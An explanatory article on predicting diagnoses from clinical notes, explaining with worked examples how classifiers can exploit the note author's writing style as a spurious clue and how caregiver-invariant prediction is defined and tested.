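# Predicting diagnoses from clinical notes without relying on who wrote them

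## What is predicted from a clinical note, and why does its author matter?

A clinical note is free text about a patient in a hospital's records, written by doctors, nurses and other staff for one another. Notes contain a lot of information that tables of measurements lack, so researchers train computer programs to read them and predict which conditions a patient has. These programs learn from notes paired with the right answers, but nothing in the training marks which features of a note are medical and which come from the person who wrote it. If certain clinicians see certain patients, and each writes in a characteristic way, the program can learn to recognise the writer and guess the condition from that. It then does well on notes from its own hospital and badly on notes from places where other clinicians see similar patients. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Data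 Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* and propose to fix it by training on extra notes, written as other clinicians would have written them.

### What a hospital stay leaves in writing

Nurses in intensive care typically write a note on the events of each shift. When the patient leaves, the responsible physician dictates a discharge summary, which covers the whole stay. *Notes*, documentation from PhysioNet, the archive that distributes the best-known collection of such texts, describes this routine. Notes written during the stay to record the patient's current state are called progress notes. The patient's record also includes radiologists' reports on scans, readings of electrocardiograms, and notes from consultants, pharmacists and social workers.

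Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes*, counted an average of 11,135 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) in the notes for each hospital admission, with a median of 6,437. A nursing note averaged 241 tokens and a discharge summary 2,195. Nearly every admission (96.7%) had a discharge summary, which is one reason researchers favour it. The summary draws on all the earlier notes and, according to *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), may also hold information that appears nowhere else.

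Discharge summaries have a roughly similar structure. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., 2026) split 300,720 of them into sections such as chief complaint, history of present illness, physical examination, hospital course and discharge diagnosis. The discharge diagnosis section had content in 98.9% of admissions, but the major procedures section had content in only 53.1%.

Within that structure, doctors can write as they like. Hsu and colleagues observe that physicians copy large amounts of data into their notes and may leave out things that only contact with the patient reveals, such as wheezing. Feder and colleagues illustrate how much two versions of one summary can differ. They could not publish real notes, so they had GPT-4, a language model, invent one and then rewrite it as a doctor with a different style might. The first version introduces a 58-year-old man with a history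 of hypertension, three days of fever, cough and shortness of breath, and infiltrates on both sides of his chest X-ray. The second says a middle-aged man "came in with a fever and cough" and omits the hypertension and the X-ray. Style cannot be cleanly separated from medical content, because a doctor's style includes what she leaves out.

### From text to prediction

Write X for the note, Y for the condition to predict (the label) and C for the caregiver, meaning the clinician who wrote the note. A text classifier is a function that takes X and returns a guess at Y. One of the simplest kinds, logistic regression, which Hsu and colleagues used, counts the words in the note, multiplies each count by a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

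$$\text{score} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j x_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the count of word $j$, usually scaled down if the word appears in almost every note, $w_j$ is its weight, and $b$ is a baseline. Suppose a classifier for heart failure has a baseline of −3, a weight of 1.5 for "furosemide" (a drug that drains excess fluid) and a weight of 2.5 for "edema" (swelling). A note with both words totals 1 and scores 0.73. A note with only furosemide totals −1.5 and scores 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the first patient but not the second. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels in the examples, and any word that improves the fit can get a weight, regardless of why it appears in the notes.

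Newer classifiers replace the word counts with a neural network. Feder and colleagues used PubMedBERT, a network first trained on biomedical abstracts. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so the vectors for "heart failure" can differ when "no evidence of" comes before it. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) uses the same network. For each diagnosis, the program computes a weighted average of the token vectors, giving most weight to the passages relevant to that diagnosis. It then measures the distance from this average to a learned "prototype" of a patient who has the diagnosis. A shorter distance gives a higher score. Both groups fed the network at most 512 tokens at a time, about a quarter of an average discharge summary.

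### Three tasks under one name

Researchers use "diagnosis prediction" and its near-synonyms for three different jobs, and the consequences of a mistake differ between them.

**Finding conditions that the note already states.** In their main experiment, Feder and colleagues extract medical concepts from the text, though they call the task clinical condition prediction. The note already contains the answer, but the program has to interpret abbreviations, negations and remarks about relatives correctly. One abbreviation that van Aken and colleagues mention, "SBP", can mean systolic blood pressure or spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, an infection of the abdomen. Hospitals can use the output to keep a list of a patient's problems. If the program misses heart failure, the next doctor may order more intravenous fluid than the patient's heart can handle. If it wrongly reports heart failure, perhaps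 because it misread a sentence that ruled the disease out, the doctor may withhold fluids that the patient needs.

**Assigning billing codes.** Medical coding translates a patient's record into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for insurance claims and health statistics. *From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of codes in the current American version at about 70,000. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) explains that a patient's codes, together with the main diagnosis, determine reimbursement. The first effect of a wrong code is therefore a wrong bill or a disputed claim. It can also do medical harm later, because hospitals and researchers reuse codes to predict mortality, detect adverse events and support decisions.

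Codes are also an imperfect record of what was wrong with the patient. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) lists undercoding, upcoding, and codes for conditions that doctors considered but did not confirm. Some codes have no basis in the available text. Zhang and colleagues point out that MIMIC-IV, a large public dataset, gives coding researchers only discharge summaries, although the coders also used other notes. The text may contain no medical evidence for such a code, which leaves the author's habits among the few clues a classifier can use.

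**In diagnosis prediction, a program predicts a condition that nobody has stated yet.** *RuCCoD* (2025), a study of Russian records, distinguishes this task from coding, where the program can read the doctor's conclusion and doesn't have to reach its own. Van Aken and colleagues used what doctors knew at admission to predict which of 1,266 diagnoses a patient would have at discharge; the average patient had 11. A missed diagnosis can delay treatment or send a sick person home. A false alarm can lead to needless tests and drugs, or draw attention away from the real illness.

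The labels in that experiment are ICD codes, so they include any coding errors. Its "admission notes" are sections cut from discharge summaries, whose writers knew how the stay had ended, and this hindsight may have shaped what they chose to mention.

### One doctor and her heart-failure patients

An imaginary hospital discharges 1,000 patients, 100 of them with heart failure. A heart specialist writes 120 of the discharge summaries, 80 of them for patients with heart failure. Her colleagues write the other 880, 20 of them for patients with heart failure. She ends every summary with "It was a pleasure to take part in this patient's care", a sentence none of her colleagues use.

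In the training data, that sentence strongly predicts heart failure. Suppose the classifier gives it a weight of 2 in the formula above. Adding her closing line to the note that mentioned furosemide would raise its score from 0.18 to 0.62, and the classifier would flag the patient even though the medical evidence is the same.

The numbers are invented, but patients are divided unevenly in practice. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, report the main diagnosis for stays in each intensive care unit of one Boston hospital. Diseases of the circulatory system, including heart failure, accounted for 71.4% of stays in the coronary care unit and 13.6% in the medical intensive care unit. Anyone who works mainly in the coronary unit will therefore write mainly about circulatory disease. There is separate evidence that a program can tell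 such writers apart by their prose.

The link between the closing line and heart failure is a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but can change elsewhere. Although it is called spurious, the link is real in this hospital and would appear again in next month's notes. Those notes would be in-distribution data, drawn from the same source and under the same conditions as the training data. Data from a different source or under different conditions are out-of-distribution, or OOD. Notes from another hospital are the usual example, but notes from the same hospital are also OOD if a new rota changes which clinicians see which patients.

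To see what this does to a classifier, take the extreme case of one that looks at the closing line and nothing else. Its results fall into four groups. True positives are patients it flags who have the condition, and false positives are patients it flags who do not. False negatives are patients with the condition whom it misses, and true negatives are the rest. Three measures build on these counts (TP, FP and FN for the first three groups):

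$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Recall is the share of patients with the condition whom the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is more familiar but less useful here.

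| 1,000 patients, 100 with heart failure | Training hospital | Same hospital, patients shared out evenly | Hospital where nobody writes the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 12 | 0 |
| False positives | 40 | 108 | 0 |
| False negatives | 20 | 88 | 100 |
| True negatives | 860 | 792 | 900 |
| Precision | 66.7% | 10.0% | undefined |
| Recall | 80.0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| F1 | 72.7% | 10.9% | 0% |
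| Accuracy | 94.0% | 80.4% | 90.0% |

In the last column, the classifier identifies no patients with the diagnosis but is still right nine times out of ten. A real classifier would also use drugs and symptoms, so its performance would drop less than this one's when the closing line stopped being informative.

High accuracy with poor recall is common where conditions are rare. *Deep Learning Models to Predict Diagnostic and Billing Codes* (Rajaram, Judd and Barber, 2025) describes a program trained on notes from a Canadian family practice. Its accuracy for diagnostic codes was 99.8%, but its precision was 55.3%, its recall 49.4% and its F1 52.2%. There were 459 possible codes, and the average visit had 1.3. If each code counts as a separate yes-or-no decision, a program that assigned no codes would be about 99.7% accurate. For comparison, the best coding system that Zhang and colleagues tested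 in 2026 reached an F1 of 67.3% on one benchmark and 57.2% on another, choosing from all 70,000 codes.

### MIMIC-III

Most research on this problem uses the MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) dataset, which covers patients in the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012. Johnson and colleagues, who built it, report 49,785 hospital admissions for 38,597 adults, plus 7,870 newborns. The adults' median age was 65.8 years, and 11.5% died in hospital. Besides notes, the dataset includes laboratory results, medications, vital signs and billing codes. Researchers get access after completing a course on protecting human subjects and signing a data use agreement.

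MIMIC's table of notes has 2,083,180 rows, according to its documentation. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) reports that only 59,652 of them are discharge summaries, so the collection consists almost entirely of shorter notes and reports. *DENSE* (2025) reports that physicians' notes alone are labelled with more than 800 different descriptions, including misspellings. Before release, Johnson and colleagues used software to remove patients' names and other identifying details from the text. This kind of procedure leaves phrasing, abbreviations and layout largely unchanged, so the text can still show its writer's habits.

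The successor, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital and is far larger, with about 546,000 hospitalisations according to *M3*, a paper on a tool for querying it. Its companion collection of notes has 331,793 discharge summaries, but Schwethelm and colleagues explain that the only other free text in it is radiology reports. The older dataset is therefore still needed to compare a patient's last progress note with the discharge summary, as Feder and colleagues do.

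MIMIC-III is useful for studying authorship because its notes table has a field for the caregiver who entered each note. Feder and colleagues count over 3,500 authors, with an average of 571 notes each. MIMIC's separate list of caregivers is longer, at 7,567, because it covers everyone who charted anything. It gives their roles (nurse, doctor, pharmacist) in free text with many typing errors.

The caregiver identifiers come from the two bedside charting systems that the intensive care units used over the period, while the discharge summaries come from other hospital records. A study of who wrote the summaries therefore has to check first how often the caregiver field is filled in for them. The person who entered a note also may not be the one who composed it, especially where physicians dictate.

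## How does a classifier come to use the author as a clue?

A diagnosis classifier can learn to use the author as a clue without being told who wrote a note. It will do so if three things are true: authors leave recognisable traces in their writing, some authors see more patients with the condition than others do, and the traces predict the condition well enough, alongside the medical evidence in the note, for training to give them weight. Researchers have good evidence that authors leave traces, but less evidence on how hospitals distribute patients among authors. Much of the rest can be worked out with arithmetic.

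### Authors leave traces

Authorship attribution means working out which of several people wrote a text. Programs usually turn each document into a vector meant to capture style, then check who wrote the documents with the nearest vectors. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) adds that an author's style shifts systematically between settings, and that modelling these shifts makes attribution more accurate. If this is also true of doctors, a doctor who writes differently in progress notes and discharge summaries may still be recognisable in both.

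Writers are easier to identify in a hospital than elsewhere. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), which covers general writing, describes identifying a text's author as an open-world task with countless possible authors and little data on each. A hospital has a limited staff, and MIMIC-III holds hundreds of notes per author on average. A diagnosis classifier has an even easier task, because it only has to distinguish authors who see many heart-failure patients from those who see few.

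In ordinary hospital data, an author's style is correlated with the kind of patient that author sees. Zhao, Alili and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Decoding Clinician Authorial Style*, separated the two by having ten attending clinicians each summarize the charts of the same 30 patients, for a total of 300 summaries. Differences between the clinicians' summaries therefore can't come from differences between their patients.

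The group first tried ten standard measures of text similarity, which compare shared words, individual characters or vectors from a neural network. A measure that responds to style should rate two summaries by one clinician about different patients as more alike than two summaries by different clinicians about one patient. Eight of the ten failed this test. Their scores mostly reflected shared medical facts, and deleting medications, numbers and similar details made little difference. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, passed on the full text but failed after the deletions. Only the Jaro-Winkler score, which compares texts character by character, passed both times.

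Zhao and colleagues suggest that Jaro-Winkler picks up habits such as ways of abbreviating, but it may detect little more than how each clinician usually opens a summary. The plain Jaro score failed, and Jaro-Winkler differs from it only in giving a bonus to texts that begin with the same few letters. A classifier could still use an opening as a clue to the author, as easily as it could use a closing line. The eight failures are also limited evidence that those measures miss style. Two summaries of one patient share diagnoses and drugs, so a measure can respond to style and still fail this test because shared content affects its score more.

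Next, the group showed a large language model pairs of summaries and asked whether the same person had written both. Given no examples (a "zero-shot" test), the model's accuracy over six trials ranged from 44.7% to 62%. Two thirds of the pairs had different authors, so a program that always answered "different" would have scored 66.7%. The model was also inconsistent, recognising 78% of the same-author pairs in one trial and 18% in another.

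The model did better after seeing labelled pairs, but only with one of three sets of instructions. When instructed to concentrate on sentence and list structure, phrasing, tone, rhythm and narration style, it reached 73% accuracy overall and 80% on same-author pairs. With the other two sets, its accuracy was 46% and 47%. Guessing would get 50%, because half the pairs had the same author.

The 73% figure calls for some caution. It is the best of three attempts, and the accuracies that Zhao and colleagues give for each type of pair imply about 71%. The test had 100 pairs, so chance alone could move the result by about nine percentage points either way, and that range doesn't account for picking the best prompt afterwards. The clinicians also wrote the summaries from charts for the study, not while caring for their own patients. Zhao and colleagues name the small number of clinicians as a limitation.

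In a later part of the same study, language models used 20 summaries by one clinician to write a style guide, then drafted new summaries from it. Clinicians who compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's drafts with their own old summaries preferred the draft 43 times and their own 35 times, and saw no difference 12 times. With GPT-4, they preferred their own summary 57 times and the draft 24 times. This suggests that a model can describe a clinician's style and copy some of it. But a clinician may prefer a draft because it is clearer, so her preference doesn't show that it sounds like her.

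Authors seem much easier to identify from notes written in actual practice. In the doctoral thesis *Rethinking Clinical De-identification*, Abdalla (2022) calls authorship attribution in clinical notes "a very easy task" compared with many of the datasets on which researchers traditionally test it. One experiment controls for the type of note and the author's role. Without those controls, a program might tell a nurse's shift note from a surgeon's report by recognising the form rather than the writer. Abdalla concludes that software that removes patients' identities from notes should hide clinicians' identities too.

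Several things could explain the gap between "very easy" and 73%. Zhao's model had a limited number of labelled pairs of summaries, all covering the same patients. Working notes contain templates, copied passages and sign-off lines as well as prose, and they reflect the author's usual patients. A diagnosis classifier can use any of these clues, although someone studying style would want to remove them.

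Researchers often remove some traces of a note's author without intending to. As part of ordinary cleaning before training their program on family-practice notes, Rajaram and colleagues removed names, punctuation and common words such as "the" and "is", corrected the spelling, and deleted the phrase "SIGNED AND VERIFIED BY", which appears in notes that physicians have signed. This cleaning left the author's vocabulary, level of detail and habits of omission in place.

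Newer models often read notes with less cleaning, so they also take in more of the author's habits. Kemp, Rajkomar and Dai (2019), in *Improved hierarchical patient classification with language model pretraining over clinical notes*, point out that older methods, such as keeping only the frequent terms, discarded much of what the notes contain. Their network read MIMIC-III notes in nearly their original form and predicted discharge diagnoses better than models that treated a note as an unordered collection of terms.

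Clinicians can leave a trace in their documentation habits as well as in their wording. *Physician Documentation Behaviors in Electronic Health Records* (2016) warns that primary care physicians differ in how often they document things, and that these differences could confound models for the early detection of heart failure.

Notes can even contain signs that the author was tired. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, studied notes written by 60 physicians for 129,228 emergency visits at one academic hospital. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish notes by physicians who had worked at least four other days in the past week from notes by physicians on their first shift in seven days. Its inputs included the note's length and readability, the share of words in various categories, and how easily a language model could predict each next word.

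On notes it had not seen, the model reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 60.1%. This means that it scored a random note from a busy physician higher than one from a rested physician 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After a heavy week, physicians wrote more predictable notes, used "I" less, and used fewer words like "believe" and "think" and more like "clear" and "never". No single feature correlated with workload more strongly than 0.1.

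Sixty per cent is a weak signal, and Hsu and colleagues stress that a correlation with workload doesn't identify fatigue as the cause. They therefore checked the model's scores against factors not used in training, and found higher scores on overnight shifts, after a week of irregular starting times, and after the physician had seen many patients that day. The figures here are from the preprint; the study later appeared in *Nature Communications*, according to the University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired*. Neither this study nor Zhao's compares trainees with senior doctors, since both used only attending physicians or clinicians.

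### Patients do not reach authors at random

Feder and colleagues assume that hospitals direct patients with certain conditions to specific caregivers. They do not measure this, but it is hard to doubt for specialties, since MIMIC-III's coronary care unit saw much more circulatory disease than its medical intensive care unit.

Shifts have a similar effect. In the emergency department that Hsu and colleagues studied, only the overnight physician sees new patients between 1 and 6 in the morning. If a condition tends to bring people in at night, it will be more common in the notes of doctors who work nights. Citing Chang and Obermeyer (2020), Hsu and colleagues say that physicians there have considerable discretion during the day over which patients they take.

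In the same department, however, patients were assigned almost at random with respect to how heavy a physician's week had been. Hsu and colleagues compared the patients that physicians saw after heavy and light weeks and found no significant differences in demographics. Of 154 presenting complaints, 10 differed at the usual 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about 8. A diagnosis classifier would therefore gain almost nothing from detecting signs of a heavy week in a note, because tired and rested physicians see much the same complaints. But the comparison holds the physician constant, so it doesn't show whether different physicians see similar patients. It also couldn't cover patient characteristics that the records miss, such as some aspects of severity.

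In the same study, the model's fatigue scores were 12% higher for notes about Black patients and 21% higher for notes about Hispanic patients than for notes about White patients, even though workload had no relationship to patients' race. The wording that the model had learned as a sign of the physician's fatigue also varied with the patient, which makes it harder to classify traces as belonging to one or the other.

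In family practice, patients usually have a regular doctor. The Canadian practice in Rajaram and colleagues' study had about 21,000 patients on the lists of 26 physicians, or roughly 800 each. The researchers used 198,802 visits by 32,425 people, so the average patient came about six times. When someone with diabetes keeps returning to the same doctor, that doctor will record the diagnosis again and again. With 800 patients each, the differences between doctors should roughly even out for common conditions but will not for rare ones.

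Chance can also link authors to labels in any dataset with many of both. Rajaram and colleagues had 139,161 training notes, 448 authors and 459 diagnostic codes. That makes over 205,000 combinations of author and code, so there was less than one note per combination on average. A rare code will appear under only a few authors even if patients were assigned to authors at random.

In this practice, the author also helped determine the label, because physicians chose the diagnostic codes for their own invoices and billing staff reviewed them afterwards. The most common code was 799, "symptoms, signs and ill-defined conditions". Suppose one doctor often uses 799 where another would give a specific diagnosis. A classifier that recognised the first doctor's notes would then be right to predict 799 more often for them, even if both doctors saw identical patients. Dividing patients evenly between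 the doctors would therefore not remove this link between author and label.

The evidence for severity is weaker. Feder and colleagues list the patient's current state among the things that can affect which doctor is assigned, but give no figures. Senior or specialised staff probably get the sicker patients in many hospitals, which would affect a classifier that predicts death or readmission more than one that detects a common chronic disease.

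In *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (2020), Khambete, Su and colleagues tested how well a classifier trained on one specialty works on others. They took sentences from MIMIC-III that named a cancer, a heart disease or a lung disease, and trained networks to judge whether the patient actually had it. The networks had an average AUC of 0.92 on new sentences from the specialty they were trained on and 0.83 on sentences from the others. Writing habits may explain part of the drop. But the researchers assigned each sentence to a specialty by the disease it named, not by its author's department, so ordinary differences in medical vocabulary could explain all of it.

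### When the author outweighs the medical evidence

An invented example shows when a classifier will use the author as a clue. Half of a hospital's patients have a condition, and two doctors write all the notes. Doctor A writes the notes for 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the well ones, and doctor B writes the rest. The notes also record a medical sign, present in 75% of the ill patients and 25% of the well ones, whichever doctor they see. We assume for now that the author can always be identified from the text.

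Bayes' rule gives the odds that a patient is ill, given the author c and the presence or absence of the sign, s:

$$\frac{P(\text{ill}\mid c,s)}{P(\text{well}\mid c,s)}=\frac{P(\text{ill})}{P(\text{well})}\times\frac{P(c\mid \text{ill})}{P(c\mid \text{well})}\times\frac{P(s\mid \text{ill})}{P(s\mid \text{well})}$$

The author and the sign can have separate factors here because, among ill patients, the sign is equally common with both doctors, and likewise among well patients. The odds start at 1, since half the patients are ill. A note by doctor A multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a note by doctor B by 1/9. The sign multiplies them by 0.75/0.25 = 3 if it is present and by 1/3 if it is absent. So for a patient of doctor A without the sign, the odds are 9 × 1/3 = 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. With 400 patients, the numbers are:

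| Author and sign | Ill | Well | Probability of illness | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sign present | 135 | 5 | 96.4% | ill |
| A, sign absent | 45 | 15 | 75.0% | ill |
| B, sign present | 15 | 45 | 25.0% | well |
| B, sign absent | 5 | 135 | 3.6% | well |

The best guess follows the author in every row. The sign changes how confident the classifier should be but never its answer. These guesses are right for 360 of the 400 patients, or 90%, and no other rule does better on these data. A logistic regression trained on enough such notes would make the same guesses. With each clue coded as +1 or −1, its weights would be ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for the author and ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for the sign.

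Suppose the doctors' rota changes and nothing else does. If each doctor sees half of the ill patients and half of the well ones, guessing from the author is right 50% of the time. If the assignment reverses, so that A sees 10% of the ill and 90% of the well, guessing from the author is right 10% of the time. A classifier that used only the sign would be right 75% of the time in all three situations, because the sign stays as common among the ill and as rare among the well. But that classifier is 15 points less accurate on the training data, so nothing in the data favours it. More notes from the same hospital wouldn't help, because the author would still be the better clue in them. The same arithmetic applies when whole institutions take the place of individual doctors, a problem that researchers call confounding by provenance.

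Let a be the share of ill patients whom A sees, and also the share of well patients whom B sees. Guessing from the author is then right with probability a, while guessing from the sign is right 75% of the time. The best classifier therefore switches abruptly from the sign to the author when a rises above 75%. At a = 76%, following the author is one percentage point more accurate than following the sign in the training hospital. If the assignment later reverses, it is 51 points less accurate.

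When a is below 75%, the author still affects the scores. At a = 70%, the classifier gives a patient without the sign a 44% probability of illness if A wrote the note and 12.5% if B did. With a threshold of 50%, it classifies both patients as healthy. But a hospital that wants to miss fewer cases might flag everyone above 30%, and then only A's patient would get a follow-up.

In practice the text reveals its author only some of the time. Suppose a program reading the trace picks the right doctor with probability t, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the condition or the sign. If it guesses "ill" whenever it thinks A wrote the note, and "well" otherwise, it will be right with probability q:

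$$q = at + (1-a)(1-t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q-\tfrac12 = 2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(t-\tfrac12\right)$$

If either a or t is one half, q is one half and the trace is useless for diagnosis. The trace helps only if the authors can be told apart and see different mixes of patients. With a = 90%, it predicts the diagnosis better than the sign only if t is above about 81%. Using Zhao's 73% for t as a rough guide would make q about 68%, although Zhao's task was matching pairs of summaries, which is different from choosing between two doctors. The classifier's answer would then follow the sign, but the author would still shift its scores.

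Real notes also contain more than one piece of medical evidence. Suppose they record three signs, each as informative as the first and independent of the others among the ill and among the well. If all three point the same way they multiply the odds by 27 (or 1/27), which is enough to overrule the author's factor of 9. If only two of them agree, the net factor is 3 and the author wins. Working through the combinations, again with authors who are always recognisable, gives these accuracies:

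| What the classifier uses | Training hospital | Random assignment | Reversed assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author alone | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| One sign | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Author and three signs | 92.8% | 70.3% | 47.8% |
| Three signs | 84.4% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

The classifier in the third row is probably closest to a real one. It has learned a good deal of medicine, which limits the drop in its performance under random assignment, but it still does worse there than a classifier trained without information about the author.

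A classifier may use the author as a clue even when a note states the diagnosis outright, because it can fail to interpret the statement. If a network is trained on a limited number of notes, a particular abbreviation or way of ruling out a disease may appear too rarely for the network to learn to interpret it. When the prediction is uncertain as a result, a familiar template or turn of phrase can shift the score.

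### How to detect the dependence

The easiest check is to predict the condition from the author's identity alone and test the predictions on held-out notes. In the example, they would be right 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. If they are no more accurate than always giving the more common answer, recognising individual authors would help the classifier little with that condition. Much higher accuracy would mean the classifier could benefit from recognising the author, though it may not have learned to.

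Researchers can use a probe to examine a classifier's internal representations, the vectors from which it computes its scores. They freeze the network, collect its representations of a set of notes, and train a second, usually very simple, classifier to predict the author from them. If this probe does better than guessing on new notes, the representations contain information about the author.

It is easy to get a positive result from a probe. Khambete and colleagues passed 5,020 randomly chosen MIMIC-III notes through SciBERT, a network trained on scientific papers, and plotted the vectors. The notes grouped mainly by type. Ultrasound and respiratory notes formed their own tight clusters, while nursing and physicians' notes overlapped. Nobody had trained the network to recognise note types or diagnose anything. A note's type is not the same as its author, but a probe for note type would presumably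 have succeeded on this network even though it made no diagnoses.

A probe can also identify the author because author and condition are correlated. The classifier that uses only the medical sign ignores the author by construction. But doctor A wrote the notes for 140 of the 200 patients with the sign, so a probe given only the sign could identify the right doctor 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Running the probe separately on ill and well patients solves this in the example, because the sign is equally common among both doctors' ill patients. Among the ill, A wrote 90% of the notes whether or not the sign was present, so the sign no longer helps the probe. If A's patients were sicker and had more signs, the probe would again identify the author, for a purely medical reason.

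A classifier may not use the author's identity even when the representation contains it. The score depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and the weights on the numbers that carry the author's identity can be zero. A probe could then identify every author correctly even though the predicted diagnoses did not depend on who wrote the note. A simple probe can also miss information that the network stores in a complicated form, so a negative result does not prove that the author's identity is absent.

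A more direct approach is to remove from the vectors whatever the probe relied on and see whether the predicted diagnoses change. If they do not, the classifier was probably not using that information. A change is harder to interpret, because author and condition are correlated and the removal may also have taken out some medical content.

Comparing scores between authors for patients with the same condition also helps. In the example, a classifier that relies on the author flags all of doctor A's ill patients and none of doctor B's, while one that relies on the sign flags 75% of each group. Differences in severity can again look like reliance on the author, so the comparison should match patients on medications, laboratory results and other records that don't depend on how anyone writes.

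Attribution methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a score, can point to suspicious phrases. Kemp and colleagues applied one to examples from their diagnosis model and found that the context near a word mattered. If such a method gives a high value to "It was a pleasure to take part in this patient's care", the model is relying on a phrase that isn't evidence of any diagnosis. A high value for "furosemide" is much harder to judge. The drug is evidence of heart failure, but the word may also identify the heart specialist if her colleagues write "diuretics" instead.

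The most convincing evidence comes from editing the note. Deleting the specialist's closing line doesn't change the medical facts, so if the score falls, the classifier was using that line. This only works for traces of the author that someone has noticed and can remove without changing anything else. If a doctor never mentions a patient's history of hypertension, there is nothing to delete, and testing for that habit would require adding the history to the note.

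## What does it mean for a prediction not to depend on the author, and what does it cost?

A predictor is caregiver-invariant if its output would be the same whichever caregiver had written the note. Deleting a sentence from a note shows whether a prediction depends on that sentence, but checking whether it depends on the author means comparing the note with those other caregivers would have written about the same patient. Nobody can observe those notes, so researchers reason from a model of how notes come about, which some hospital notes fit poorly.

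### A model of how notes come about

Feder and colleagues use four variables. The patient's condition Y produces the medical content of the note, written $X^*$, which is everything relevant to the diagnosis that does not depend on who is writing. The caregiver C turns that content into the text X. Finally, C and Y are linked, because hospitals direct certain patients to certain caregivers. Together these give the probability of any combination of the four:

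$$P(Y, C, X^*, X) = P(Y)\;\tilde P(C\mid Y)\;P(X^*\mid Y)\;P(X\mid X^*, C)$$

The factors describe how common the condition is, which caregivers see patients who have it, what medical content it produces, and how each caregiver puts that content into words. Only the factor with the tilde may change from place to place, so a hospital in this model is one way of assigning caregivers to patients.

The unconfounded distribution describes an imagined hospital where every caregiver is equally likely to see every patient, whatever the patient's condition. With K caregivers, $\tilde P(C\mid Y)$ is 1/K for every caregiver and condition. In the example where doctor A saw 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the well ones, this is the new rota that splits both groups evenly.

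### Lemma 1

Feder and colleagues prove that the best classifier for the unconfounded distribution has two further advantages. Their proof assumes that the medical content $X^*$ is recoverable, meaning that some function $e$ computes it from the text without error, so $X^* = e(X)$. It also assumes that $X^*$ is sufficient, meaning that once $X^*$ and the caregiver are known, the rest of the text provides no further information about $Y$.

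Under these premises, a text offers a classifier the medical content and some hints about who wrote it. In the unconfounded distribution, the caregiver's identity carries no information about the condition, so the hints are worthless. The best classifier picks the most probable condition given the medical content alone:

$$h^*(x) = \arg\max_y\; P_\perp(Y = y \mid X^* = e(x))$$

The symbol $P_\perp$ stands for the unconfounded distribution.

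This classifier has the same error rate under every assignment of caregivers. Its guess depends only on $X^*$, so its error rate depends only on the joint distribution of $X^*$ and $Y$, which is $P(Y)\,P(X^*\mid Y)$ and does not involve $C$.

It also has the lowest worst-case error. Write $R_P(h)$ for the error rate of a classifier h under assignment P. Then for any rival h:

$$\max_P R_P(h)\;\ge\; R_{P_\perp}(h)\;\ge\; R_{P_\perp}(h^*)\;=\;\max_P R_P(h^*)$$

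The rival classifier's worst error is at least its error on the unconfounded distribution, because that distribution is one of the possible assignments. On that distribution, its error is at least that of $h^*$. Since $h^*$ has the same error under every assignment, the rival's worst error can't be lower than that of $h^*$. In the two-doctor example, $h^*$ uses only the medical sign and is right 75% of the time under any rota.

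The guarantee covers only changes in which clinicians see which patients. Suppose that at another hospital the sign is just as informative, but only 10% of patients are ill. The odds of illness for a patient with the sign are then 1/9 × 3, or 1 to 3, so the best guess is "well" for everybody. That guess is right 90% of the time, while following the sign is still right 75% of the time.

The K caregivers in the model are those in the training data, but another hospital employs different people. Lemma 1 extends to them only if e also extracts the medical content from their notes. The lemma therefore applies better to a new rota of the same caregivers than to a new hospital, although failure at new hospitals motivates the work.

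### Three kinds of independence

"The prediction does not depend on the author" can mean at least three things. The strictest is counterfactual invariance, which *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines for any attribute that should not influence a prediction. Let X(c) be the note that caregiver c would have written about a given patient. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to the caregiver, or caregiver-invariant, if f(X(c)) = f(X(c′)) for any two caregivers c and c′.

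Independence given the label, written $f(X) \perp C \mid Y$, requires the predictor's outputs to have the same distribution for every caregiver, both among patients with the condition and among patients without it. Equal error, the property in Lemma 1, requires only that the overall error rate stay the same under every assignment.

In Feder's model, counterfactual invariance implies independence given the label, because every caregiver's ill patients have the same mix of medical content. Independence given the label implies equal error, because if the classifier misses the same share of every caregiver's ill patients, moving those patients between caregivers cannot change the total number missed. Neither implication holds in reverse.

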